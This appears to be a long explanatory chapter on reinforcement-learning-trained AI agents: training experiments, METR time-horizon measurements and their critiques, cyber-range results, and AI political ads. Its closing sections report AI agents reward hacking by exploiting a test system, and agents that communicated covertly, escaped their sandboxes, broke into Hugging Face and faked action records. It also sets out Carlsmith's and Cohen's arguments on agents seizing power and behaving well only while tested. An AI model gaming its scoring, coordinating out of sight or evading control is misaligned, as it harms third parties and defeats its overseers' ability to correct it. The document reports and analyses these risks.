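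Imitation alone provably teaches the model how often each next step appeared in the examples for a given destination. It does not teach the model to join two known routes into a new one. More training on the same examples made the model worse on new pairs of start and destination, while reinforcement learning made it better.

With a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 otherwise, the basic policy gradient is mathematically the same as imitating the model's own successful attempts. As the model improves, it finds valid routes that were missing from the original examples, and these become new training data.

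During training, the model came to produce a valid route on every attempt for the training pairs, but the number of different routes it found in 100 attempts fell until only one remained for each pair. Suppose the model chooses each of two equally good routes half the time. By chance, one batch contains 55 examples of the first and 45 of the second. The update makes the first slightly more likely, and because both routes earn the same reward, nothing restores the balance. Over many updates, the split drifts until one route has nearly all the probability. As variety disappeared, accuracy on new pairs also began to fall.

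A penalty for moving away from the original model preserved variety but limited accuracy, because it also discouraged good steps that the original model rarely took. Q-learning, the method behind the Atari agents, kept many routes and did better on new pairs. But it needed a penalty for each invalid step, and few office tasks come with a check on every step. With a reward only for the whole route, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

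Wang and colleagues used a single-layer model, so their experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in large models. GRPO also differs from the basic method they analysed, because its drift stops once all 16 attempts at a question succeed and every advantage is zero. Variety can still shrink before then.

### Learning when to plan

An agent also has to decide how often to plan. ReAct-style agents reason before every action, which is slow and can make them keep changing plans. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (*Learning When to Plan*, 2025) tested different planning frequencies in Crafter, a simplified version of the survival game Minecraft, and in a search through a partly hidden network. They ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 100 times in each environment.

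The model did best when it planned every few steps. It lacked direction without plans, and when it made a new plan at every step, it backtracked more than any other agent in the network search. Telling it to plan "only when necessary" did not work reliably because it tended to plan either always or never.

The team then trained a smaller model to make this choice. It first learned to imitate 1,024 games played by the larger model, which had planned at intervals of 2 to 12 steps. The team then trained it with reinforcement learning, applying a small penalty for every token used for planning. The resulting agent learned faster than one trained without plans and reached harder goals. When the team skipped the imitation stage, allowing the model to plan made it perform worse. In this experiment, reinforcement learning refined planning only after imitation had taught the model to plan.

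Even the best agent never collected a diamond, Crafter's final goal, on its own. It succeeded when a person wrote its plans, which suggests that it was better at carrying out long plans than at devising them.

### Does the training add abilities or draw them out?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

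Suppose a pre-trained model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) has risen from 5% to 45%, but the share of problems it can be expected to solve at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) has fallen from almost 100% to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models did better with only a few attempts per problem, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 of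 the hardest problems it had solved in another test and found sound reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses did not explain the results. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did increase the range of problems that a model could solve.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern for a newer model and calls the result decisive. But its test had only 30 problems, so the drop in pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3% is a difference of one problem.

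The best evidence for new abilities comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), because the researchers knew everything their model had seen in pre-training. In pre-training, the model learned to shorten strings of letters one rule at a time, for example by replacing "ae" with "c" and then "bc" with "a". The researchers then gave it problems, most of which were too long to solve this way within the output limit. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the pre-trained model solved 17.5% of them and none at the two hardest levels.

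After reinforcement learning, the model could solve even the hardest problems reliably within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts beyond the rules it had practised, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step. Training the model to imitate its own successes worked less well, because a successful attempt can include invalid steps, which the model then copies. GRPO also uses failed attempts, making the steps that are common in them less probable. Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar results when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to simplify logical circuits.

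Reinforcement learning may also be able to add more abilities when models use tools. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied the number of attempts and the number of rounds in which an agent could use its tools. The trained agent's lead grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. *KARL* (2026), a report on agents that answer questions by searching, found that a trained agent's best score in two attempts beat the original model's best in sixteen. This is weaker evidence because the original model might catch up if given more than sixteen attempts.

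The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies start with models that have different abilities. *Primitives and Paths* argues that the effect of rewards depends on what a particular model can already do. If the model sometimes solves a problem, rewards mainly make it more reliable. If it knows the steps but rarely combines them, rewards can produce a new ability, provided the model occasionally succeeds. If it lacks the steps, rewards alone achieve little. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that when new abilities do appear, they are partly due to search, interaction and new information.

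The dispute also matters less for agents than for mathematics. A model can try a hard equation 128 times and the user can keep an answer that checks out, but an agent booking a trip cannot buy 128 tickets. Raising the agent's success rate from 5% to 90% therefore makes it a useful product, whether or not the model already had the ability.

### Which tasks come early and which come late

The method works first on tasks that a program can check and an agent can attempt quickly. DeepSeek generated R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts in about 650 successive rounds of 8,192. If all the attempts in a round ran at once, the rounds would take 11 hours with one-minute attempts, almost two years with day-long attempts, and about 54 years with month-long attempts.

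| Task | How to check the result | Typical time for one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Compare the final answer | Minutes |
| Fixing a fault in a program | Run the tests | Minutes to hours |
| Ordering from a copy of a shop | Inspect the final order | Minutes |
| Writing a good novel | No reliable automatic check | Hours, plus the time to read it |
| Running a small business | Profit, which also depends on luck | Months or years |

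Engineers can train a second model to score work that no program can check, but the first model may learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. DeepSeek avoided such scorers for reasoning tasks. For general requests, it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because longer use risked the model exploiting their mistakes.

Booking a trip is between the two extremes. Engineers can copy an airline's website, reset the copy after every attempt and check the final booking automatically. The copy will not include every change the airline makes to its real site, so an agent trained on the copy may still fail on the real site.

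## 2025–2026: how long a task agents can finish

Researchers have measured agents' progress more closely in programming than in most other work because programs can check code automatically. The best-known measurements come from METR, the Berkeley non-profit whose chart drew wide attention in 2026. Agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than with single steps, so METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) compared them by the length of the tasks they could finish, measured by the time a skilled person needs.

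### How the measurement works

By early 2026 METR was using 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from a few seconds of human work to about 30 hours. METR turns the results into one number for each agent:

1. Skilled people attempt each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one person's hour and another's four hours give two hours.
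2. The agent attempts each task six times, with software tools and a limit on time and text.
3. A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Staff look for attempts that tricked the program and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as follows, where p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes:

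log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

A larger α means a more capable agent, and a larger β means the chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer. Suppose α is 4 and β is 0.5. At a 50% chance of success, the left side is 0, so log₂ t is 8 and the agent's 50% time horizon is 256 minutes. At an 80% chance, the left side is 1.39, which gives an 80% time horizon of 37 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run unattended, as people often assume. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. Doing many short jobs in a row doesn't give an agent a long horizon either. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could share them out. METR's typical long task is more like debugging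 a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The horizon therefore measures sequential decision-making fairly directly.

The human times come from people new to the task, such as a contractor on the first day. An employee who knows the program might need much less time.

### From 30 seconds to 16 hours

Journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives the 50% horizons of the main models up to February 2026. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May.

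| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the first ChatGPT model | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1, full version | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The last two figures are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours, and METR warns that it can't reliably measure anything longer with its tasks.

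METR had already enlarged its task set in January 2026, from 170 tasks to 228, to measure more capable agents. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the other times are estimates. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated.

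The larger set also changed the estimated speed of progress:

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not retest the oldest models, so both figures in the first row use their original results.)

A time horizon that doubles every 196 days, or about seven months, grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 131 days, or a little over four months, grows 6.9-fold. Some of this difference comes from the choice of tasks. Switching to the new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the measured growth between them faster. But the speed-up doesn't depend on the new tasks, because the old ones also gave a much shorter doubling time for models from 2024 onwards.

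On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a set of much longer, more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

Agents did worse on the new tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did this less well than people. The results were probably weaker because such work lacks verifiable rewards. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits this explanation, because the three measures on which it found faster progress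 mostly covered programming and mathematics.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The earlier arithmetic for long tasks gave an agent the same chance of failure at every step. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that METR's results might follow the same rule, with minutes of human work in place of steps. If H is the 50% horizon, an agent with a constant failure rate finishes a task of length t with probability

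p = 0.5^(t / H)

Setting p to 0.8 gives t = 0.32 × H, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon for every agent.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, lists METR's 50% and 80% time horizons for GPT-5 and o3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives both for Opus 4.5. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the energy and technology writer Ramez Naam reads an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Mythos Preview off METR's chart.

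| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | 80% horizon observed | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours | 5.2 hours | 4 hours | 0.25 |

(The GPT-5 figures are METR's first estimates, from the smaller set of tasks.)

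All four ratios are below 0.32. The agents fail more often on fairly short tasks than the constant-rate model predicts, given how well they do on long ones.

The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in how well they suit an agent. In METR's tests, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

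A mixture like this lowers the ratio even if the agent fails at a constant rate within each task. Suppose the agent's 50% horizon is 8 hours on half the tasks, which are familiar, and 30 minutes on the other half, which are unfamiliar. Overall, its success rate falls to 80% at 20 minutes and to 50% at about 90 minutes, a ratio of 0.22, the same as o3's. The success rate falls quickly at first because the agent fails many of the unfamiliar tasks, then more slowly because it still completes most of the familiar ones.

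Nguyen and Fithian found more evidence for this explanation. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. That share would be about 60% if success depended only on the agent, the length of the task and independent luck on each attempt.

This leaves unsettled Ord's idea about what happens within a single task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that time-horizon curves can't show how the risk of failure changes during a task, because different patterns of risk can produce the same curve. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information, but using them this way depends on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data.

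The differences between the four ratios probably mean little. Opus 4.5's is by far the lowest, but METR's interval for its 50% horizon ran from under two hours to about 21 hours. Nguyen and Fithian also report that the curve predicts unseen results better when all agents share one β than when each has its own, and a shared β implies the same ratio for every agent.

The choice of curve hardly affects how models rank. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tried both a constant failure rate and METR's logistic curve on a public collection of mathematical programming problems. The rankings were much the same, and the horizons were similar. The choice matters far more when high reliability is needed. Extending GPT-5's figures to 99% success gives a horizon of two minutes with a constant failure rate and about half a minute with the logistic curve.

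The mixture is also partly good for users. If people can learn which tasks to give an agent, one that always succeeds on a third of its tasks is more useful than one that succeeds a third of the time on every task.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

A horizon measured on programming doesn't apply to other work. In July 2025, METR's Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng estimated horizons from existing tests in several fields. The best models had horizons of about an hour or more on many tests of reasoning and coding, but only about two minutes on tests in which an agent operates a computer through its screen, possibly because the agents had poor tools. Tesla's self-driving software had barely improved in three years.

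METR found exponential growth in most of the fields, and it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The ranking of fields by horizon is broadly what one would expect from the training methods, since mathematics and code are much easier to check than driving. However, the computer-use figure predates personal agents such as Muse.

In some fields, task length may be the wrong measure of what agents can do. Kwa and Cheng found that the time humans took to answer questions about a video was a poor predictor of whether a model could answer them. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study of a broad range of labour-market tasks that found a similarly weak relationship. A figure such as "a two-hour horizon" means little when an agent is about as likely to fail a ten-minute task as a two-hour one.

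### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Even in programming, difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to infer how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI, then compared this with how long the tasks took humans. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

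Most of the progress from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 fell within this flat stretch, so the chart probably exaggerates that progress. But Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into minutes, the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. They are more doubtful about extending the measure, since nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising at the same rate for tasks that take weeks.

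The writer Nathan Witkin argues more broadly in *Against the METR graph* that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR had itself listed many ways its tasks are unrealistic. A program scores them all, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or limit the resources an agent can use. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people, rather than a program, judged their work as a whole.

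ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis in several ways that test Witkin's complaint about the human times. If METR's testers were consistently slower or faster than typical professionals by as much as the testers differed from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects short and long tasks equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

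This reply supports the trend much better than it supports the individual figures. ErnestScribbler acknowledges that the slope could be wrong too if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, and the public data don't show whether it did.

### Is 50% success enough?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, objects that finishing a task half the time is a very low standard. Horizons measured at 80% success partly answer this objection, and they are much shorter. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

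METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The 50% horizon is the easiest to measure. METR also found that the 50% and 80% horizons had grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher reliability. If so, Marcus's objection applies to how far agents have come but not to how fast they are improving. Later figures from AI companies make it less clear whether the rates are similar outside METR's tests.

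### Shorter horizons in real work

OpenAI and Google have both published data on how often agents complete real internal research tasks. Naam calculates from these data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. On METR's tests, Mythos Preview reached 80% success on tasks of 4 hours, which is 15 to 27 times longer. Naam argues that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

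OpenAI's own figures give a more mixed picture. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports estimated success rates for tasks in two ranges of length. Fitting METR's type of curve to the midpoints of those ranges gives rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
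| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizons are approximate because they come from extending a line through two points to much shorter tasks. Still, they suggest that Naam and METR are each partly right. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Agents at OpenAI became much more likely to finish a long task, but not much more reliable on short ones.

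The shorter horizons also arise partly because METR times people who are new to a task, whereas OpenAI's estimates concern work in its own field. Naam says METR's times may be up to ten times longer than an expert would need. This alone could account for the difference between 16 hours on METR's tests and about 2 hours at OpenAI, although the two figures also come from different companies' models. It doesn't explain the whole gap at 80%.

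The rest probably comes from variety in the work, as it did in the test of constant failure rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% that involved launching them and 25% that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. An agent with such uneven abilities can complete many long tasks and still fail too many short ones to reach 80% overall. For a company deciding what to delegate, the success rate for each type of work is more useful than any single horizon.

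### A test on a simulated network

Evidence of long-task ability also comes from simulated cyberattacks, a test that doesn't use human completion times or fitted curves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, builds simulated company networks and measures whether agents can break into them. This takes a long series of actions, each of which depends on what the agent has already found.

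In December 2026 the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had compromised its most difficult network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Mythos Preview did in April.

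GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. The conditions favoured the agents because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a set-up mistake gave the agents extra access at the start. The result is therefore stronger evidence of the agents' persistence than of their ability to attack a real company, since an agent that often lost track of its plan could not have succeeded in every completed run.

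## How the risks of the two families differ

An agent can do harm through its own actions. For example, the persistence that lets it break into a simulated company network could do harm on a real one. Generative models usually cause harm through people who believe, publish or act on their output, such as a fake video or a false paragraph.

### Generated content and the 2026 midterms

AI-made political ads first appeared regularly on American screens during the 2026 midterm campaigns. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, finds them through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own viewing. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 by early September, up from 33 in May. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reported 220 ads by 11 October and $137 million in spending on them, compared with less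 than $50,000 in the whole 2024 election cycle. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the final total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That total is probably too low, since the Wesleyan project can miss unlabeled ads.

One AI-generated political ad showed Democratic politicians hiding in a Trojan horse, an obviously fake scene. Another showed a realistic James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, saying things he had never said. Some campaigns only touched up real footage, and Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (2026) notes that viewers of these ads have trouble telling whether they are seeing something false.

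Before an ad could mislead anyone, a sponsor had to approve it, a broadcaster or website had to run it, and a viewer had to believe it. AI made only part of this process cheaper. The ad maker Fred Davis estimated that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate, but campaigns still had to pay to show the ads to voters.

*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (NHPR, 2026) reports political analysts' view that the ads made little difference. More than 90% of the money behind them supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Those losses are weak evidence that the ads were ineffective, because nobody knows how the same races would have gone without them. The Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser expects that by 2028 viewers won't be able to tell AI ads from filmed ones, which would remove one check on the ads'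 influence.

The law provides another, patchy check. About 30 states have rules on deepfakes in campaign ads, but not all of them require a disclaimer. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of the ads found by October had no disclaimer. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the last 30 days before an election. According to PolitiFact, AI ads about Talarico had already appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times by late June.

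Generated content can also do harm without persuading anyone. A fake sexual image humiliates the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake. But someone still has to make and share it, so the police or a court can usually look for a responsible person.

### Agents and unnoticed errors

An agent needs no audience, and longer tasks leave more room for harm that nobody notices, because they contain more actions to check.

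Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a human reviewer catches 90% of the harmful ones:

| Actions in the task | Chance of at least one harmful action | Chance that the reviewer misses at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |

The last column is probably optimistic for long tasks. A reviewer reading a record of 1,000 actions is likely to pay less attention to each one, and may find a mistake only after the agent has based hundreds of later actions on it.

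Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that oversight should depend on how independently a system acts. A program that follows a fixed workflow may need little supervision, while an agent that chooses its own steps needs more testing and monitoring. They also warn of problems that no agent would cause alone, such as collusion.

### Carlsmith's argument about power

An agent could also do harm on purpose, in the sense that its plan requires people not to stop it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks this worry into six premises about the period up to 2070. Each one assumes that those before it are true:

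1. Developers will be able to afford AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would seek it but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
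5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, gave the first premise a probability of about 65% and all six together about 5%. This implies that if the first premise is true, the probability that the other five are all true is about 8%. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

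Two of his definitions separate the families. A system does "agentic planning" if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans for its objectives. It has "strategic awareness" if that model is good enough to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it gained more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo planned, but its model covered only a Go board. A model like GPT-3 could write a business plan on request, but that isn't agentic planning unless the system does it to advance an objective. Language models trained to act combine broad knowledge of the world with practice at pursuing goals.

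Planning can make an agent dangerous because power is useful for almost any goal. An agent can do more with more money or computing power, and it can't finish a task after someone has switched it off. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid the clean-up. A capable agent with the wrong objective might try to avoid containment, and it would then treat each improvement in containment as a new problem to solve.

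Carlsmith also lists reasons why such systems might never matter much. Tasks such as translation don't seem to need planning, specialised systems may be more efficient, and the risk could push companies towards other designs. He thought the systems' usefulness would probably outweigh these reasons, and the agents companies have released since 2025 support this view. The third premise remains much more uncertain, because it depends on what training does to a system's objectives.

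### Cohen's argument about reward

Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has a more specific account of how training could go wrong. A long-term planning agent prefers whichever plan it expects to serve a goal best over a long period. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that if people promise such an agent reward and may later withhold it, the agent has a strong incentive to remove people from the process.

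Cohen explained the underlying assumptions in a 2024 podcast interview with Jakub Kraus:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about what is going on.
2. It acts rationally when uncertain, so it gathers information whenever that is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't rule out in advance that interfering with the delivery of its reward would bring high reward.
4. Experiments with that delivery process are not extremely costly.
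5. Some course of action is available that it can expect to succeed in taking control from people.

A booking agent's reward might be a score that a program records after checking the trip. Everything the agent has seen would fit both the hypothesis that reward comes from good bookings and the hypothesis that it comes from the recorded score. The agent can test which is right by changing the score. If that works, it no longer needs to book anything to get reward, and the main remaining threat is that someone will correct the score or switch the agent off. The agent can never reduce that risk to zero, so more control over its surroundings always helps a little.

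How far ahead the agent plans strongly affects whether trying to take control is worthwhile. Suppose it earns 1 unit of reward a day, with a 1% chance each day that someone stops it for good. It can expect about 100 units in total. If taking control would cut the daily risk to 0.1%, it could expect about 1,000 units. Even if a failed attempt earns nothing, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 10%. An agent that cares only about the next ten days can expect 9.6 units by behaving and 10.0 by taking control, so it should try only if success is at least 96% likely.

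Cohen has proposed a design based on this difference. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward from the current session, which ends before the door opens. It would have little incentive to influence the outside world, but it could not do fast-moving commercial work.

Safety tests may not reveal whether an agent would escape human control. According to *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, testers can find out only by giving it a real opportunity to escape, which is risky. They can offer a fake opportunity instead, but an agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well until people trust it. Cohen warned that years of good results from agents that can't recognise tests would be weak evidence about agents that can. He and his colleagues therefore proposed banning the development of sufficiently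 capable long-term planners and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them.

The argument's weakest assumption is that a trained agent would pursue reward itself. Training strengthens behaviour that earned reward, so the resulting network might pursue good bookings, or something that merely accompanied them in training, rather than the score. Cohen acknowledged that many people would refuse a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, and that nobody fully understands why. He expects highly capable reinforcement learners to be different, because considering other possible sources of reward would help them earn more of it. This is plausible for an ideal learner, but nobody has proven that it holds for neural networks.

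### Agents that begin as imitators

Today's agents also start out as imitators of people, so they differ in character from a program trained only to pursue reward. Cohen partly agrees. He told Kraus that improving an imitator only makes it resemble people more closely, and that the chatbots of 2024 were a hybrid whose strength came mainly from imitation. Developers have since used far more reinforcement learning, which makes his point less reassuring.

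They often add a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model, which should keep the agent's behaviour fairly human. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which Cohen co-wrote, explains why this may fail. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the trained agent always does something to which the original model gave probability p, the divergence is

log(1 / p)

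A good predictor of human behaviour has to give some probability to behaviour it has never seen, because people do surprising things in unfamiliar situations. Reinforcement learning can then pick out a simple strategy that earns reward, even if no person would have used it. A KL penalty for departing from the predictor may be too small to prevent this. If the predictor gives a behaviour a one-in-a-million probability, the penalty for always choosing it is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. With a typical weight of 0.01, that falls to 0.14, much less than a reward of 1 for success.

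The experiments in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) found that training tends to amplify simple behaviours instead of human-like ones, but the models were too weak to test the full theory. As a remedy, the paper proposes a more pessimistic imitator that would avoid anything its human demonstrators would never attempt, but nobody yet knows a practical way to build one.

### Reward hacking

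Reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend, is the most direct evidence about these arguments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an old example in which an agent playing a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the race. Language models usually take simple shortcuts too, such as finding the answer on a public website.

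More capable models find more elaborate exploits. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a software package. The agent found a previously unknown flaw in the system that tested its work, used it to reach the original package, and copied the package into its answer. Its written reasoning included a brief question about whether this was allowed. The agent received a high reward, so training made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the test system became more common during one training run.

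This supports part of Cohen's argument, that training can reinforce interference with scoring when the interference works. It does not show that the resulting agents want reward for its own sake, since they may only have learned a habit that often led to reward.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure what they could do.

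Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident over six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. They mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because they already had a way to produce the answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. Their reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

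Impossible tasks were an important cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents kept looking for a way to pass instead of giving up. They were also wrong about the scorer. It did not check their methods, so the attack gained them nothing.

No person had to believe, publish or use anything for this harm to occur. It also went unnoticed for a long time. The first message between agents appeared on 12 May, and an internal team saw some of the activity later that month, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what it meant. OpenAI began shutting the agents down only after an alert on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had hacked real systems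 during pre-release tests. The testing dilemma is therefore already a practical problem, because a test of dangerous abilities can itself cause the damage.

The incident only partly fits Cohen's theory. The agents did try to interfere with their scoring, and Wijk and colleagues found faked records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, apparently as small trials. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others, which is odd for a system that maximises its own reward. They also tried to fool the automated scorer rather than people, and wrote openly about this in their reasoning.

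Ajeya Cotra, who had earlier forecast AI progress from biological comparisons, was one of the investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she judged that the incident was more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months before to a full AI takeover. She expected that agents would probably be able to keep a hidden, unauthorised operation running inside an AI company within six months. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to finish their tasks and found communication and concealment useful.

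These views are compatible. Carlsmith's argument requires only a goal that access and concealment would help to achieve, not malice. Cotra's timing is much less certain. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Was it safer for generative models to come first?

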